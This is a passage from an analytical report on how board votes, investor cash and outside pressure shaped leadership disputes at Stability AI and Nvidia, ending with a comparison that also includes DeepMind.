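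### Stability AI: a majority of the votes and a shortage of cash

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The next month, its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on interviews and company documents, reports that smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million just weeks earlier.

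At that valuation, investors in the round bought about a tenth of the company. Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined the board, and Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta became an observer, although SiliconANGLE (2024) counts Lightspeed among the investors with board seats. By the end of January 2023, Viswanath was telling the company that it should hire a new chief executive.

Relations worsened that summer. In June, Forbes published allegations that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and Stability's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by how little cash the company had, and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before.

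Both firms left the boardroom in the autumn. Coatue gave up its seat on 5 October, reportedly because the chipmaker Intel's investment in Stability had created a conflict. On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders, demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company negotiate a sale. It also asked how much Mostaque, his wife and two other executives had been paid, and called for non-executive directors to approve future bonuses. Mostaque said the board had always approved such payments.

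Coatue could not enforce any of this. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had a majority of the voting power and that there was no mechanism to remove him. The board by then consisted of Mostaque, the executives Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge, and an early investor, Jim O'Shaughnessy. If each director had one vote, all three of the others would have had to vote against Mostaque to dismiss him, and two of them worked for him. With a majority of the shareholder votes, he could then have replaced them.

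Coatue could still make it harder for Stability to raise money, because new investors would want to know why an existing one had lost confidence. The letter leaked within weeks. Fortune (2023) reported in November that Stability was exploring a sale under pressure from investors over its finances.

Stability AI badly needed new money. It was spending an estimated $8 million a month as of October 2023 and had failed to raise funds at a $4 billion valuation, according to Maginative's *Stability AI's CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns*. At that rate, the $101 million it had raised 13 months earlier would have lasted less than 13 months, though this is only a rough guide because the company also had some revenue and had spent less at first. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no large cloud company as a backer. Intel and later the server maker Supermicro invested around the end of 2023, but doubts about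 the company's future remained.

Staff were also leaving, and voting control could not replace their skills or pay for computing. SiliconANGLE lists five vice presidents who left within a year, along with Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, researchers behind Stable Diffusion.

Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024 and left the board, Fortune (2024) reports. Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, took over as interim co-chief executives. Mostaque said he still had majority control of the shares. He attributed his departure to the strain of the job and added that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business."

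The shortage of cash probably contributed to Mostaque's departure that March, but the evidence is circumstantial. He stayed for five months after Coatue's letter, and there is no public record of an investor making funding conditional on his leaving. He may have been exhausted, as he implied, or the loss of his best researchers may have persuaded him to go. If money was the reason, his votes could not have helped, because they allowed him to defeat any attempt to dismiss him but not to make anyone invest.

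That June, a group that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested a reported $80 million in the company and changed its leadership. Coatue and Lightspeed, which had failed to force Mostaque out under the old structure, also took part in the investment after he left. Parker became executive chairman of the board, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. The film director James Cameron joined the board in September.

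### Nvidia: eleven days without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and had run it for 33 years when he resigned. Nvidia is not a frontier AI developer, but most frontier developers train their models on chips it designs. The company has a single class of voting stock, of which Huang has owned less than 4% in recent years. He therefore lacked the super-voting shares that protect Zuckerberg and Musk.

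The press reported that Jensen Huang had had extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate. The board said it had confidence in Jensen Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. The same day, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to run the inquiry.

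The board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive and director on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced it the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, Harvey Jones became the board's first chair, and the directors began looking for a permanent successor. It is unclear whether the directors had asked Huang to leave. Nvidia calls his departure a resignation, but a photo caption in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes him as having been "removed."

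On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

#### The board's reasons and the pressure on it

Nvidia gave two main reasons for the decision. After several meetings with Huang, the directors were satisfied about his "candor and ability to lead." Input from senior levels of the US government had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones added that the decision was in the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers.

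The directors' investigation was still under way, and they had published no findings, both when they accepted the resignation and when they reversed it. They may have learned something in private, but otherwise the investigation cannot explain either decision.

The share price is a more obvious explanation. Nvidia's stock fell sharply after Huang left and rose about 34% by midday on the day he returned (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). If the whole rise was due to his return, investors had valued the company without him at about 75% (1/1.34) of its value with him. Some of the rise may instead have come from investors' relief that the government was on Nvidia's side.

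Technology founders also campaigned for Huang. Musk lobbied for his return, and Paul Graham wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made "a huge mistake." The board could have refused to reinstate him, since Kress was running the company and no one is known to have had the votes to replace the directors at once, although Dan Ives, a financial analyst, told Fortune that it "had no choice." But the company had just lost a quarter of its value, and the directors could expect opposition from shareholders at the next annual meeting.

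President Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement on 22 November, the day before the vote. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump later cited the attorney general's assurance that officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done. Trump also claimed to have "convinced" the board, but the directors have acknowledged only receiving the government's input.

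The board had a good reason to consult the government, because directors cannot check what intelligence agencies know about a foreign agent. But the administration was advising them while the president campaigned for a particular decision. The administration also decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and directors would have that in mind even if nobody mentioned it. There is no public evidence that officials made a threat.

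Huang returned, but a committee of independent directors will now oversee export controls and national security, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee. Jones stayed as chair, and Nvidia announced no departures from the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats when he returned.

#### The Senate hearing of 3 December

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Huang also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. His account supports the view that the White House took an active part, but it doesn't show how much this influenced the directors.

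Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked whether Huang had misled the board. Huang replied that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors and that they had not asked him directly until recently. Ricketts said he didn't believe him and called for subpoenas of the board members. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about chip sales and national security, not "who Mr. Huang slept with," according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

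The table separates what Huang or Nvidia has acknowledged from claims that nobody had established by early December.

| Subject | Acknowledged | Alleged or still under investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang's affairs | He was unfaithful and did not volunteer this to the board | That he misled the directors |
| Alice Huang | The two had a relationship | That she had ties to Chinese intelligence; Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset |
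| Smuggling | Huang believes that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China | That Nvidia broke export rules; Huang says it complied |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 | That it diverted chips to China, which it denies |
| Nvidia's disclosures | Nvidia is cooperating with government inquiries | That it misled investors, which the US securities regulator is reportedly examining |

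A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That counts in their favour, but it is not a finding that no wrongdoing occurred, and the board's own investigation was still open. NPR points out that Huang's statement about smuggling reversed what he and Nvidia had long maintained. The directors had vouched for his candour ten days earlier.

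### Comparing the cases

| | DeepMind | Stability AI | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Google had all of them | Mostaque claimed a majority | Many shareholders; Huang had less than 4% |
| Seats | Google could replace any director | By late 2023, three executives and an early investor | A board that could act without Huang |
| Need for cash | High, and Google paid | Urgent | Low |
| Dependence on the leader | High, but Google would have kept the laboratory | Disputed; Coatue wanted him gone | Very high, in investors' view |
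| Outside pressure | Little in public | Coatue's letter and wary investors | Share price, technology founders and the president |
| Outcome | Google refused independence | Mostaque resigned | Huang returned after 11 days |

Voting power alone explains the outcome only at DeepMind. Money and dependence on the leader help explain the other two. Mostaque left Stability AI despite his claimed majority, as he depended on investors who had lost faith in him. Huang returned to Nvidia despite owning a small stake, because investors feared losing him. Hassabis was valuable to Google too, but he was asking it to give up control permanently, while Nvidia's directors only had to reverse a decision they had made less than two weeks earlier.

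Such explanations are easy to find once the outcomes are known. The table has five factors and only three cases, so many other explanations would fit just as well. The disputes also concerned different issues: a legal structure, a founder's management and finances, and a chief executive's private conduct and its possible effect on national security. None was about whether to release a dangerous model.

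These disputes also became public because they went badly. When a founder accepts a board's conditions or an owner grants a laboratory more freedom without a dispute, journalists have little to report. Famous cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often boards succeed. Studies of thousands of startups, such as those by Wasserman and by Ewens and Malenko, provide better evidence, although they cover few companies that resemble a frontier developer.

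If Mostaque's account of his votes is right, the Stability AI case shows that a voting majority does not guarantee that a founder will stay in charge. Nvidia's case shows that a chief executive with few votes can still have considerable power over the board. To learn which pressures matter most, researchers would need to record votes, cash and staff loyalty at many AI companies before a dispute begins, and include companies where nobody resigned.
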